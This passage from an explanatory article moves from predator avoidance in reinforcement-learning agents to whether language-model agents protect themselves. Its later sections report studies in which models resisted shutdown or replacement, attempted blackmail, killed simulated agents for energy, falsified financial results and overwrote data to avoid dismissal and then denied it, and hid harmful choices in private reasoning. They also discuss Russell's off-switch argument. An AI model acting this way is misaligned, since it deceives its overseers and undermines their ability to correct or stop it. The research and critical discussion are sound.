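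Early in training, the agents stood still near the starting point for long periods. The maze agents never waited at the entrance, but in ForageWorld staying put earns reward until the agent runs low on food or water. After roughly 20,000 rounds of training, or 1.3 billion steps, the agents rather suddenly began to travel further, make more tools and balance food against water. Their defence against predators also started to improve, more gradually. (The default settings list step 20,000 as the point where the program prunes the network, removing most of its connections. If the two counts use the same unit, pruning may have contributed to the sudden change, though agents without it performed about as well.)

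### How the agents dealt with predators

The agents could make swords and fight, but they mainly evaded predators. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained other agents that couldn't harm predators, and those agents moved in similar ways and survived about as long.

Trained agents spent about 26% of their steps asleep and unable to flee. They typically slept in corners, which the researchers interpret as a way of reducing contact with predators. The environment has a setting that turns predators off, but the researchers don't compare where agents sleep with and without them. That comparison would show whether the agents chose corners for safety.

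Exploration also helped the agents avoid predators. They began by moving in widening loops until they had covered most of the arena, then mostly travelled directly between food patches they had found. They kept exploring a little, which let them discover shortcuts between safe regions and food. In a later article with the same title, *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026), the researchers write that they hadn't expected such orderly exploration, since the reward gave the agents no incentive to explore beyond what survival required.

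The most detailed evidence comes from 7,978 choices that five agents made about which patch to return to. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a *logistic regression* to these choices to estimate how each feature of a patch changed the odds that an agent would choose it.

| Feature of the patch | Coefficient | Change in odds per unit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time since the last visit | −0.598 | −45% |
| Cows seen there | +0.531 | +70% |
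| Error in the agent's sense of position there | +0.095 | +10% |
| Encounters with predators there | −0.093 | −9% |
| Meals eaten there | −0.080 | −8% |

The units are probably standard deviations, since the coefficients have similar margins of error. If so, one standard deviation more predator encounters would lower a patch's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 48%. Offsetting the effect of one standard deviation more cows would take almost six times that increase in predator encounters. The predator effect is statistically significant (95% interval −0.146 to −0.040), but the analysis treats choices as independent, and choices within one episode may not be.

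This result could also arise without any memory of predators. The researchers defined a choice as the agent's situation 50 steps before it ate at a patch, so an agent that set off for a dangerous patch but fled or died before eating wouldn't count as having chosen it. Patches where predators are common would then seem to be chosen less often, even if agents headed for them as often as for any other.

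Memory helped the agents survive. Agents without it got stuck in small loops and died significantly sooner. But this result doesn't show how much memory helps against predators, because lifespan depends on finding food as well as evading predators, and an agent that can't remember where it found food may starve.

### Rewarding balance

ForageWorld's reward resembles *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, a theory of why animals find food and water rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define primary rewards as outcomes that meet a bodily need. In the usual version, each internal variable, such as blood sugar, has a *set point*, and the *drive* $D_t$ measures how far the body is from its set points at step $t$. Reward is the reduction in drive:

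$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

If the set point for food is 10 and a meal adds 3, an animal at 4 gets a reward of 3 for eating. An animal at 8 gets only 1 because it overshoots to 11, and an animal already at 10 gets −3. ForageWorld's reward is cruder. It depends only on whether each level is above or below half, and an agent loses nothing by eating too much.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking these rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable. Adding up the discounted rewards shows why:

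$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The agent can't change its starting drive $D_0$, so it collects the most reward by keeping its later drives small.

Rewarding stability can still fail to reward survival. If rewards stop at death, then by the same sum, dying is worth exactly as much as staying forever at the last drive. An agent killed by a predator just after a good meal, with all its needs met and no injury counted, would lose no reward. It might even gain, because a living agent will get hungry again. This is another case of the reversal that Martin and colleagues described. To make the agent avoid predators, the designer has to count injury as a departure from a set point or assign death a large drive. ForageWorld avoids the problem for healthy agents by including health in the reward and rewarding them for every step they live.

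Several papers extend the theory with deep learning. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) uses an agent that moves freely around a square and consumes resources as it needs them. Its internal state drifts out of balance if it does nothing. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the approach to eating over long periods.

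*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) adds that the agent's body should be "vulnerable", meaning that the agent becomes less able to look after itself as its condition worsens. An injury then does more harm than its immediate effect on the drive, because it also makes later needs harder to meet. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, argues that combining homeostasis with reinforcement learning lets biological agents learn complex survival strategies. That is plausible for hunger and thirst, where a growing need warns the agent before it dies, but a sudden attack may come without such a warning.

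### Prey that learn against learning predators

Prey can also learn to evade predators when food plays no part in the reward. In *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, Li, Li and Zhao (2023) trained prey and predators together. A prey agent received −1 when a predator caught it, and the predator received +1. The prey learned to flock and swirl in groups, although the reward did not depend on grouping. The predators also developed tactics, including ways to disperse the prey.

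The penalty is the same size as in Han and colleagues' maze, but these prey had no goal to reach. Without a goal, discounting favours caution because a later capture is penalised less. At the maze's discount factor of 0.995, a capture now counts as −1 and a capture 100 steps later as −0.61. The result suggests that a mild penalty can be enough to teach evasion when prey give up nothing by evading. It doesn't show how these prey would have weighed danger against food. Their predators also kept learning, unlike the maze's.

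People wrote the reward in both ForageWorld and this experiment, but in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) it evolved. Simulated prey and predators inherited reward functions that set how rewarding they found eating, moving, and seeing prey or predators. They learned by reinforcement during their lives, and their energy determined whether they reproduced or died. Prey commonly evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which the study compares to fear. The explanation is that an individual can't learn from its own death, so it needs to be born with some aversion to predators.

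In some runs, though, prey evolved positive rewards for seeing both predators and other prey. The study interprets the attraction to other prey as a social reward that kept groups together. A lineage can therefore survive even if its members find seeing predators rewarding.

### What differs from the maze

The ForageWorld agents learned to evade predators through standard reinforcement learning, without the special penalties that Han and colleagues added. But the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

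| | Maze | ForageWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | +1 for the goal, −1 for capture | Up to 0.5 per step for staying in good condition |
| Cost of waiting one step | 0.5% of the goal's value | None while all levels are above half |
| Discount factor | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Longest episode | 300 steps | 100,000 steps |
| Memory | None described | Recurrent network |
| Training | 100,000 steps | 3 billion steps |
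| Arena | Same layout | New layout every episode |
| Main algorithm | TD-MPC2, which plans three steps ahead | PPO, which has no explicit planning |

How waiting affects reward is a strong candidate for the cause, because it gives the two kinds of agent opposite incentives. Higher stakes alone seem less likely to be enough, since Han and colleagues' agents didn't wait even when the penalty was amplified. Training time could also matter a great deal. ForageWorld agents got better at handling predators only after more than a billion steps, although their world was much harder to learn and PPO usually needs more training steps than algorithms that reuse past experience.

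The difference in behaviour is also smaller than it appears from the two descriptions. Han and colleagues measured waiting, routes and success, while Simmons-Edler and colleagues measured sleeping places, movement and food choices. Nobody has counted how often a ForageWorld agent waits for a predator to leave, so it isn't clear whether these agents would look cautious by the measures Han and colleagues used in the maze.

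### Self-preservation or a reward that tracks survival?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues froze the agents' networks before testing them, so reward could no longer change how they behaved. The agents would have avoided predators even with the reward switched off, because avoidance had become part of their policy.

It is still unclear whether the agents were trained to preserve themselves or to stay in good condition. The two nearly always go together in ForageWorld, but the reward formula makes one exception. An agent with three of its four levels stuck below half loses 0.1 reward at every step, so if it can't recover, it does better by dying sooner. An agent that valued survival for its own sake would still try to stay alive. Nobody has reported testing what the agents do in this situation, and the results so far fit an agent that stays alive only to get more reward.

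Natural selection favours survival as a means to reproduction, as in Clark's asset-protection principle, but animals, like agents, may avoid predators without aiming to stay alive. A mouse that flees from an expanding dark disk may just be responding to an alarming sight. Mice can also fail to fear a real pursuer, as did those that rode on Lai and colleagues' robot. Similarly, a trained ForageWorld agent would presumably approach a new kind of predator that looked like a cow.

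## Do language-model agents protect themselves, and does the maze result bear on that?

The agents described so far learned by collecting reward in a simulated world. A *large language model* learns mainly by predicting text that people have written. It becomes an agent when a program describes a situation to it and carries out the actions it writes in reply. People often write about danger and escape, so a language model might be cautious in the maze without any training there. Han and colleagues tested this by letting GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, steer their simulated mouse.

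### GPT-4o in the maze

At each step, GPT-4o received a picture of the arena and a written description of the task, and replied with one move and a one-line explanation of its strategy. Like the trained agents, it could see the predator only when nothing blocked the view. It often went straight in with no apparent plan, while writing that it was "moving cautiously" and "staying alert" to the unseen predator, but it tried to escape when it met the predator.

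Han and colleagues found this behaviour closer to the trained agents' than to the mice's, and they suggest that language models may lack something like anxiety or fear. But they ran fewer trials with the language model than with the other agents because of the cost of using it, and they don't report the number of trials, the success rate or the waiting rate. They tested only one language model, GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

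The prompt makes the result harder to interpret. Its instructions were to reach the goal while avoiding obstacles and a predator that was trying to catch GPT-4o, but it didn't specify what would happen if the predator succeeded. It also gave no reason to hurry, so discounting can't explain GPT-4o's haste as it might explain some of the trained agents'. However, the prompt required exactly one move per reply and never mentioned staying still, though GPT-4o could have waited by giving its current position as its next move. The printed prompt also contains no record of earlier moves or sightings, which would have helped in deciding how long to wait.

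The prompt ended with a sample reply that moved the mouse to (0.20, 0.45), with the goal at (1.0, 0.5). If the mouse entered at the opposite corner, this single move covered about a fifth of the distance across the arena. The sample explanation was about avoiding places where the predator might be. GPT-4o may therefore have copied both the bold move and the cautious explanation. Replacing the sample move with a pause would show how much the example influenced GPT-4o.

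### Killing for energy and crossing poison

GPT-4o looked much less reckless in a study where it was told plainly that it could die. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food. Agents used two units of energy to move and one to stand still, and gained 50 by finding a food source. In the prompt, the researchers told the agents that they would die when their energy ran out and that they could kill other agents to take their energy, but didn't tell them to survive.

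In the starvation test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food on the grid. An agent that killed its neighbour could gain at most enough energy to stand still for 20 more steps or move ten times. The standard instructions said that the grid contained food, so the agents had some reason to think that extra time might save them. In another version, the researchers added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

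In a separate test, an agent was told to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The path was safe in one condition, but in the other the agent had to cross poison, and the prompt included a warning that stepping on the poison would soon be fatal.

| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Obeyed, safe path | Obeyed, poisoned path |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
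| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the standard prompt and in one of six with the "game" prompt. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time. The claim that attack rates exceeded 80% is based on this model alone. Five of the eight models never attacked in the starvation test, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in most trials.

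Masumori and Ikegami argue that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since it attacked less when an extra sentence in the prompt told it that it was playing a game. But that sentence changed nothing about energy or death. If the sentence did cause the drop, GPT-4o may have been playing whatever role the prompt suggested. In one trial an agent announced its attack by saying "Apologies, but I need energy to survive", which sounds like a line from a story. The basic prompt encouraged such language by asking each agent to describe its thoughts and feelings.

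The results of the poison test were also mixed. Obedience fell from 100% to 33% according to the paper's summary, but only three of the eight models showed that drop. Some models may have refused because the task looked impossible, since an agent that dies on the way can't fetch the treasure. The three models that always obeyed moved about 6.7 squares north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path. They may have died before reaching the treasure, although it may also have been closer in that version. A model could also have taken the warning as a hint that the user didn't want it to go.

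Only GPT-4o behaved in both tests as a general drive to survive would predict, killing for energy and avoiding the poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials but always walked into the poison, while GPT-4.1-mini never attacked but usually refused to cross. GPT-4o also ran straight into the maze, although the two studies may have used different versions of the model. Its caution may depend on how explicitly a prompt describes the danger. The poison was visible and the prompt called it deadly, while the maze predator was usually hidden and the prompt described only a threat of being caught.

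The maze result may also depend on how well GPT-4o interpreted the layout. In another test, Masumori and Ikegami found that models gathered two to three times as much energy when given the coordinates of nearby objects as when given a map drawn in text characters. GPT-4o had to work out the maze's walls and distances from a picture, so it may have tried to find a sheltered route and failed.

### Agents threatened with replacement

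Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, studied a threat closer to those that office software might face. They gave four language models the job of reporting a company's yearly results, and told the models that they would be dismissed after consecutive losses and that their work might not be checked. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three.

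Each model went through the five years five times. All the reports for the profitable years were accurate. The models reported false profits in 7 of 20 runs in the first loss-making year, 10 in the second and 14 in the third. They often overwrote the original financial data too, and three of the four models denied doing so even when the researchers showed them evidence.

The increase fits the threat, which concerned consecutive losses. But a model that had already falsified one report might have falsified the next to keep its story consistent. Comparing good and bad years also doesn't isolate the effect of the dismissal threat, because an accountant has no losses to hide in a profitable year. A model might invent profits to please the board even if its own position were safe. Testing the model with the same losses but no threat would show how much the threat added.

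The larger part of the study was SurvivalBench, a set of 1,000 written dilemmas in which a model could either act ethically and risk being shut down or protect itself by harming others. The researchers asked 20 models for two replies to each dilemma, a "superficial thought" for users to see and an "inner thought" that would stay hidden. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its public replies and 92.7% of its hidden ones. For Grok-4, the figures were 2.7% and 68.2%. Claude Opus 4.1 chose the harmful option in less than 3% of each kind of reply, but refused to answer about a third of the dilemmas.

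Lu and colleagues conclude that many models hide their willingness to cause harm. However, asking a model for a secret thought as well as a public reply encourages it to make the two differ. One version of Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern, choosing harm in 25.3% of its public replies but only 1.3% of its secret thoughts. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to reveal a model's real thoughts and that their instruction can itself make replies malicious.

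Their later tests on three small models suggest that this effect was large. They asked each model for a single reply, then added one of three short passages to the prompt. The table shows the share of dilemmas in which each model chose the harmful option.

| Model | Hidden reply | Single reply | With "mission" passage | With "value" passage | With "long-term" passage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
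| Qwen3-8B | 25.8% | 8.2% | 46.4% | 14.6% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0% | 6.3% | 14.1% | 10.5% | 7.8% |

Llama chose harm less than a tenth as often when it gave only one reply. The "mission" passage had the largest effect on all three models. It said that completing the mission mattered most and that a model that was shut down could no longer help anyone. This presents self-preservation as a means to a goal, so the result suggests that some models act on that reason when they are given it. It doesn't show that they would generate it unprompted. The "long-term" passage is harder to interpret because it told the model outright that somebody's interests might have to be sacrificed.

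The researchers also identified a pattern of activity inside each model that accompanied self-preserving replies. Strengthening the pattern made the model choose harm more often, and weakening it made the model do so less often. The pattern might represent a motive, or it might represent how a self-preserving character would behave. Lu and colleagues explicitly leave open whether models have anything like a personality.

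### How strong is the evidence on shutdown?

Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research have tested more directly whether language-model agents resist being switched off or replaced, and Chin (2026) reviews their tests in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*. Some models interfered with a shutdown or tried to prevent their replacement, at rates that differed greatly between developers. Clear instructions to accept shutdown usually reduced the resistance, but some models still resisted. Newer Claude models rarely or never attempted blackmail in a test where earlier ones often had, although Anthropic found other kinds of misbehaviour in later tests.

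These results show that some models can find a way to keep running and will sometimes use it in an experiment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines how far such results support broader claims and rates the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", based on two influential studies of models available up to mid-2025. The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the behaviour is.

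Both studies found some self-preserving behaviour, but Uuk and colleagues describe several other explanations for it. The scenarios made the threat very obvious and sometimes left a harmful act as the only way for a model to achieve its goal. The model may have been solving a puzzle, following instructions or playing a part. Some models justified their actions by their value to the organisation, not by any interest of their own. In one study, the behaviour became much less common when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat.

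Neither study tested less obvious forms of self-preservation, such as gathering resources long before any threat appears. Because the settings were artificial, the studies could have overstated how common self-preservation is, or missed forms of it that would matter in practice.

According to Chin, Palisade's researchers suggest another possible explanation, which is that models may learn to work around obstacles because developers reward them for correct answers in mathematics and programming. A model could then resist shutdown because it would prevent the model from finishing a task, even if the model placed no value on its own survival.

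### Does almost any goal give a reason to keep operating?

In 2008, long before these tests, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a rational system with almost any goal would develop certain "drives". As Chin summarises them, the system would try to become more efficient, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For example, a chess program whose only goal is to win has a reason to avoid being switched off during a game. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this general idea *instrumental convergence*, because systems with very different final goals would converge on the same means.

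(Some philosophers dispute part of the list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent that abandons its goal has not failed to take a necessary means to any goal it still has. This objection concerns the protection of goals. An agent that lets someone switch it off halfway through a task still has its goal and can no longer achieve it.)

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun took the opposite view in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), arguing that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. *The Selfish Machine* quotes a passage saying that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled", so people can choose the goals that intelligence serves.

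*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the online argument that the essay started. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered with an imaginary robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it finishes, but the robot can first press a button that disables the person. According to the passage quoted in *Fetch The Coffee!*, the best policy is to press the button however small the risk of being switched off, and the robot needs "no built-in survival instinct" to do so.

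Suppose the coffee is $n$ steps away, the person will switch the robot off with probability $p$, and pressing the button takes $\Delta$ extra steps. The robot does better by pressing it when:

$$\gamma^{n+\Delta} > \gamma^{n}(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1-\gamma^{\Delta}$$

If pressing the button takes no time, or the robot doesn't discount future reward, any risk above zero is enough to make pressing it worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.995 and a button that takes one step to press, the risk has to exceed 0.5%. This is the break-even formula for the maze without the penalty for capture. The robot protects itself when doing so loses less reward than it would otherwise expect to lose, and a maze agent should avoid the predator under the same condition.

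Russell's example involves a single goal, but in 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a result about many goals. Uuk and colleagues summarise it as showing that most reward functions make it optimal for a reinforcement learning agent to keep a range of options open.

Suppose, for example, that an agent can end up in one of four states, one of which is being switched off, and that it can reach the other three only by staying on. If someone assigned rewards to the four states at random, without favouring any of them, each state would have the highest reward a quarter of the time. For three quarters of the possible reward functions, a patient agent would therefore do best by staying on. With 99 other states instead of three, that share would be 99%.

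Turner and colleagues' proof assumes that the agent knows its environment completely and follows an optimal policy. It also assumes that the environment has a kind of symmetry, in which the options left after one choice include a matching copy of those left after the other. "Most" means most possible reward functions, with none given special weight, but designers don't choose rewards at random. They could, for example, penalise every state except being switched off, which would reverse the result, much as Martin and colleagues showed for idealised agents.

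In his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Turner wrote that he often agreed with Russell and with Yoshua Bengio, another participant. He thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points, but he doubted that the debate had changed many minds. The two sides were partly discussing different things. Zador and LeCun denied that machines would want to survive for its own sake, while Omohundro and Russell argued that machines would have reasons to survive in order to achieve other goals. Both claims could be true. But people can't rule out self-preservation just by choosing a machine's goal, because Russell's robot has exactly the goal its designer chose and still has a reason to survive.

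### Does the maze support either side?

The maze result is consistent with Omohundro's argument that an agent will protect itself when doing so helps its goal more than it hinders it. Capture set the agents back so little that even a perfect agent should have accepted some risk to save time. The result therefore supports Zador and LeCun less than it first seems to, even though the trained agents had no evolutionary history and ran past a predator that mice approached with care.

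The trained agents seem to have taken more risk than their reward justified. This doesn't refute Turner and colleagues' theorem, which describes optimal policies and doesn't predict what an agent will learn from 100,000 steps of imperfect training. If the agents misjudged the danger or had too little experience of waiting, they could have failed to avoid capture even though they had good reason to avoid it. The theorem also adds little here, because the designers had already given the agents an explicit reason to avoid the predator.

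The theorem applies even less directly to GPT-4o, which was never trained on the maze's reward. Its instructions were to reach the goal and avoid the predator, so when it ran into danger, it was doing part of its task badly, whether or not it cared about surviving.

The results don't establish Zador and LeCun's view either. They argued that a survival instinct need not arise in machines. One group of reckless maze agents is consistent with that claim but doesn't show how often it holds. The ForageWorld agents learned to evade predators without evolving, so evolution is only one source of danger avoidance. These agents also fit the instrumental argument better than the maze agents do, because they had more future reward to lose. But their designers made that reward depend on the agents' condition, so the agents didn't discover the value of staying healthy while pursuing some unrelated goal.

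Masumori and Ikegami suggest that language models absorb survival strategies from text written by humans, who did evolve. If so, a model could act to preserve itself without having inherited an instinct or worked out that survival serves its goal. This might also explain why the models' behaviour varied so much with the wording of the prompt. Masumori and Ikegami leave open whether such behaviour reflects real goals or learned patterns of text.

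### Would training an agent to avoid danger make it resist shutdown?

The owner of a delivery robot wants it to avoid stairs, but not to avoid being switched off. An agent can do one without the other. The maze contained no person with the authority to stop a run, so it couldn't reveal any resistance to shutdown. The shutdown tests also show little about whether a model would wait for a predator to pass.

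Training an agent to avoid damage could still teach it to avoid being stopped. Suppose a designer tries to prevent crashes by giving a robot a large penalty whenever a run ends early. If a person's stop command also ends the run early, the robot will receive the same penalty and learn to avoid being stopped. The designer could prevent this by penalising only crashes and estimating the reward the robot would have received if nobody had stopped it. The work on *safely interruptible* agents that Chin cites similarly aims to make an agent indifferent to interruption.

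The feature that keeps a Sarsa agent away from a cliff could also make it harder to supervise. If a supervisor sometimes took over and made a robot step back from its work, and the run then continued, Sarsa would count the forced steps in its values, as it counts random moves beside a cliff. The robot might then start to avoid places where takeovers are common. Q-learning would ignore the forced steps.

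De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) provide some related evidence about language models in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They deliberately trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on single replies that argued for its continued operation. Some versions of the replies gave first-person reasons, such as the knowledge and unfinished work that a shutdown would destroy. The researchers then tested the model in 36 new conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events, and another model scored how self-preserving the trained model was.

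The model trained on the most explicit reasons produced the strongest arguments for keeping itself running. In one conversation, it acted as a university help-desk assistant, and a user repeatedly asked for a short note about an account migration. Its replies kept recommending that the university leave the assistant available during the migration. The behavior had therefore carried over from single written replies to longer conversations in new settings. But the comparison can't show how much the reasons mattered, because even the version without a first-person stake recommended keeping the model running, on practical grounds.

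De la Fuente and Conmy also worked with a larger model trained to answer according to a philosophy of impermanence, an approach meant to discourage self-interested misbehaviour. This training could keep harmful behaviour low in tests, but later training on harmless, unrelated material could erase its effect.

All these experiments dealt with written attitudes to shutdown and related behaviour, not with physical danger. They show that the effects of training on one kind of self-preservation can spread to similar situations. They don't show whether a robot that has learned to fear stairs would also become less willing to be switched off. That probably depends on whether its training treats falling and being switched off as the same kind of loss.
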